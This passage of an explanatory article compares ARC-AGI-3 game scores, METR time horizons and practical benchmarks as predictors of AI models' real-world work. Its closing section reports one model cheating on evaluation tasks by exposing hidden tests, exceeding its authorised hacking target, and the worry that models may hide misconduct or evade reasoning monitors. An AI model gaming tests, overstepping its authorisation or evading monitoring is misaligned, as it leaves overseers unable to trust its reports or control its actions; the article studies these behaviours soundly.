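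The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had large positive weights for three tests of office and computer work and for the Factorio Learning Environment, and negative weights for image and video tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Factorio may belong with the computer tasks because models play it by writing programs over a long session. If so, Factorio scores could be a better guide to computer work than BALROG scores, but a borderline component is weak evidence for this. ARC-AGI isn't among the benchmarks with the largest weights on either component, so the published weights don't show whether abstract puzzles measure anything extra.

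Epoch AI filled in missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The first component also has two possible explanations. In what the article calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers train for each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But if a company trained a model heavily on games, the model should also get better at work in the deep world, while only its game scores would rise in the contingent one. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

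Researchers can study written tests using far more models than the 39 in Game Arena's combined rating. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to separate real differences in ability from measurement noise.

### When everything improves together

Scores on different mental tests also correlate in people, but less strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) gives an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50. The models behind Epoch AI's 0.73 come from different years, and nearly everything about them improved over that time, so the higher figure doesn't show that models' abilities are more unified than people's.

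Suppose two abilities have nothing in common except that developers improve both. Scores on each rise by 15 points a year, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two scores would have a correlation of 0.82 among models released evenly over five years, but only 0.04 among models released within the same six months.

Epoch AI warns about this effect. One measure it includes has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Someone choosing between newly released models needs to know whether the correlation holds among models of similar age, which is much harder to establish.

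### METR's time horizon

The best-known attempt to measure autonomous capability directly is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. It isn't how long the model can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

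METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time and *p* the model's chance of success,

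ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.5 makes the left side zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>. If time is measured in minutes, a model with α = 4 and β = 0.8 has a 50% horizon of 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32 minutes. The same model would have an 18% chance of completing a two-hour task, and its 80% horizon would be just under 10 minutes.

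The table sets some horizons from 2026 beside the same models' ARC-AGI-3 scores in the Standard harness.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | not reported | 62.7% |

The Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and Sol's from METR (2026). Astra's comes from a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The update used a larger set of tasks, so Astra's figure isn't strictly comparable with those for Opus and Sol.

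The first row is the most informative. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours, yet it scored almost nothing on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which successful human testers finished in a median of 8 minutes. Its ARC-AGI-3 score was therefore a poor predictor of its ability to do long software tasks.

### How far to trust the horizon

METR's exact figures are uncertain, particularly for recent models. Its earlier task set included few very long tasks, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The figures also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimates of individual models' horizons changed by between −57% and +55%.

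The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set lacked valid human times, so METR used an expert's figure. In the new set, most of the times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that if the human times were off by as much as individual people's times differ, horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

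Even an accurate horizon doesn't measure progress evenly. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the method doesn't build in the exponential trend, because it calculates horizons without using models' release dates.

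The trend has continued. Faisal reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

### Other kinds of work

METR has found similar growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ greatly, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its software tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when judged on the overall quality of their work instead of by an automatic check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model METR had tested by then succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of its tasks.

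For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research. Claude Opus 5.5's work was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR's staff still didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There are too few of these tasks to support a separate trend line.

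OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate an 80% horizon for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. These multiples are rough because they depend on an adjustment and an extrapolation, but the calculation alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

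Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 with their best official harness. A near-perfect score on that benchmark's unfamiliar games evidently doesn't ensure that a model can do this work, and a score near zero didn't rule out the ability to do long programming tasks.

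These cases don't rule out a correlation, because Fable 5.2 could fall short of the standard and still do autonomous work better than models that are worse at games.

### How much a general score already predicts

In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) compared METR's horizons with an overall capability score that combines results from many benchmarks. Among 14 reasoning models, the score accounted for 97.7% of the variation in horizons. A game benchmark could therefore explain at most another 2.3% in this sample.

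The close fit may be largely due to timing, because newer models had both higher scores and longer horizons. A forecast is a better test, and Donahue made one before METR had measured Claude Mythos, predicting a horizon of 16 hours. When METR added an early version of the model a month later, it also posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours, so the result could hardly show whether the forecast was accurate.

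### Software and computer tests

Individual benchmarks of practical work, such as Terminal-Bench (typed commands) and OSWorld (ordinary computer programs), provide another comparison. The table covers three models, all tested on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. All figures except Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score come from OpenAI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
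| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 72.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing software without its source code) | 55.9% | 12.5% | 88.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 90.4% | 95.0% |

Astra leads on every test, so the interesting comparison is between Sol and Opus 5. Sol did better on the mathematics and science questions and on the ARC-AGI-2 grids. Opus 5 did better on ARC-AGI-3, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and DeepSWE. For this pair, the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 predicted results on three of the four practical tests better than the written questions did.

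Supporters of interactive tests would hope to see this pattern, but it comes from only one pair of models. Several of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and Sol does much better than the other model on SRE-Bench, which also tests practical work. The Standard harness put Sol at a particular disadvantage, so the order on ARC-AGI-3 might change with a different harness.

The sizes of the gains match less well. From Sol to Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 55 points, compared with 21 on Terminal-Bench, 7 on OSWorld and 1.4 on DeepSWE. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and DeepSWE may have little room left to separate good models. Still, a business that inferred from ARC-AGI-3 that Astra was eight times as good as Sol at programming would have overestimated the improvement.

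### An open problem solved, simple games failed

GPT-5.6 Sol has the most strikingly inconsistent results. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, yet OpenAI reports that it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. The conjecture holds that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice.

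Some of the gap came from the harness, since OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings. Sol could also play other unfamiliar games. It beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets one of a model's greatest successes, a solved conjecture, against an ARC-AGI-3 score, which is an average over 55 games. Mathematicians can check a proof no matter how many attempts came before it, while every wasted move in a game lowers the score. An average over 55 open conjectures would presumably have been very low as well.

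Even with the better settings, Sol scored below the average human tester, though few of those testers could have proved the conjecture. ARC-AGI-3 lacks the vast literature and clearly stated goal that a model has in mathematics. One would expect the remaining gap if Sol was much better at using what it had learned in training than at working out an unfamiliar situation by acting in it. Astra closed most of this gap within two months, so it wasn't a lasting limit of language models.

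### Did ARC-AGI signal what was coming?

ARC Prize claims that the first two versions of its benchmark signalled the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents, which is also a claim about what scores predict. The *ARC-AGI-3* report even calls ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark of its time to identify precisely when leading models began to reason.

The claim about reasoning has some support. For five years, language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 even as developers made them much larger and trained them on far more text. Models that reasoned at length then did well. A test that one kind of system fails and another passes can reveal a change that would be hard to see in steadily rising scores. But ARC-AGI-1 showed the change only when OpenAI's new model was tested, so it confirmed the advance rather than forecasting it. The preview of o3 had also trained on about three-quarters of ARC-AGI-1's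 public training tasks, which may have exaggerated the jump.

The link between ARC-AGI-2 and coding agents is weaker. Scores on many benchmarks rose during 2025, and METR's horizon measured progress on software tasks directly. To demonstrate predictive power, ARC Prize would need to show that ARC-AGI-2 scores identified the best coding agents more accurately than other tests did. If leading models had overfitted to ARC-AGI-2, as ARC Prize believes, some of the rise in scores came from practice with grids, which has no obvious connection to programming.

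ARC-AGI-3 has so far been a poor signal of changes in software work. Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September 2026, while METR's time horizons kept growing at roughly their previous rate. The difference is partly due to the scales, since any test scored from 0 to 100 can show a sudden jump as models pass through its range of difficulty.

In METR's results, models can complete long tasks when the answers are checkable, but they perform poorly on tasks that require judgment. These results better fit a different prediction, made by Chollet and colleagues, that reliable automation requires knowledge of the field and a way to check answers. When deciding which jobs to give a model, checking whether a job meets these two requirements may be more useful than looking up the model's ARC-AGI score.

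### Unfamiliar games or real tasks?

The argument for using unfamiliar games as tests is that they isolate a model's ability to learn on the spot. A model that passes a programming test may have practised thousands of similar tasks, so its score reflects both what it already knew and what it worked out during the test. In ARC-AGI-3, little of a model's existing knowledge should help. The ability to learn from a few observations matters in jobs that are likely to produce situations nobody prepared for, and a test built from familiar work could overstate that ability.

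People who prefer tests based on real tasks can reply that employers don't care where a model's skill comes from. Most work relies heavily on knowledge, and a test that excludes knowledge leaves out much of what makes a worker useful. Predicting success on a company's software from success on METR's software tasks also requires a much smaller leap than predicting it from success on a puzzle game, though results from OpenAI, Google and Epoch AI show that it is still a considerable one.

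On current evidence, tests based on real tasks are a better guide than games to where a model can be used now, at least in software. Game scores could plausibly predict how well a model handles unfamiliar work, but nobody has shown that they do.

The two positions imply different results, so a large enough study could decide between them. Researchers would give the same models written tests, unseen games and tests of practical work, using the same kind of harness throughout. The models would need to have been released within a short period, so that general progress didn't produce the correlations. The models would then do long, real jobs, some familiar and some involving tools or procedures invented for the study, and experts would grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If game scores improved predictions for the unfamiliar jobs after allowing for the other two kinds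 of test, ARC Prize's position would gain strong support. If they didn't, there would be little reason to use game scores to choose a model for work.

Such a study would be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest ARC-AGI-3 run cost $17,300. At that price, testing 90 models once would cost about $1.6 million, not including the cost of running them on jobs, though smaller models would cost less.

A cheaper experiment would test whether training a model to score higher on games also makes it better at autonomous work. A developer could train one copy of a model on thousands of practice games, give another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and compare their work on unfamiliar jobs. If only the game scores differed, companies could raise those scores without making their models better workers.

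### Capability and conduct

Neither kind of test measures how a model will use its abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depends on how METR treats cheating. In some tasks, Sol put code in its early submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness.

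| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. When a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success measures how well the model can pass by any means. For an employer, a model that can do a job but fakes the result may be worse than one that can't do it.

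A more capable model can also be less likely to exceed its authorisation. When OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task, Sol, with its usual safeguards removed, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the more capable Astra never did. The software around a model also affects its conduct. On OpenAI's computer-use safety test, an automatic reviewer cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%. METR suspects that the prompt and the wording of the instructions also influence how often a model cheats.

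Developers therefore have to test conduct separately, but a model may pass those tests by hiding its misconduct. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Astra's 0% could mean that it respects limits better or that it is better at recognising when it is being watched. When OpenAI asked both models to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.
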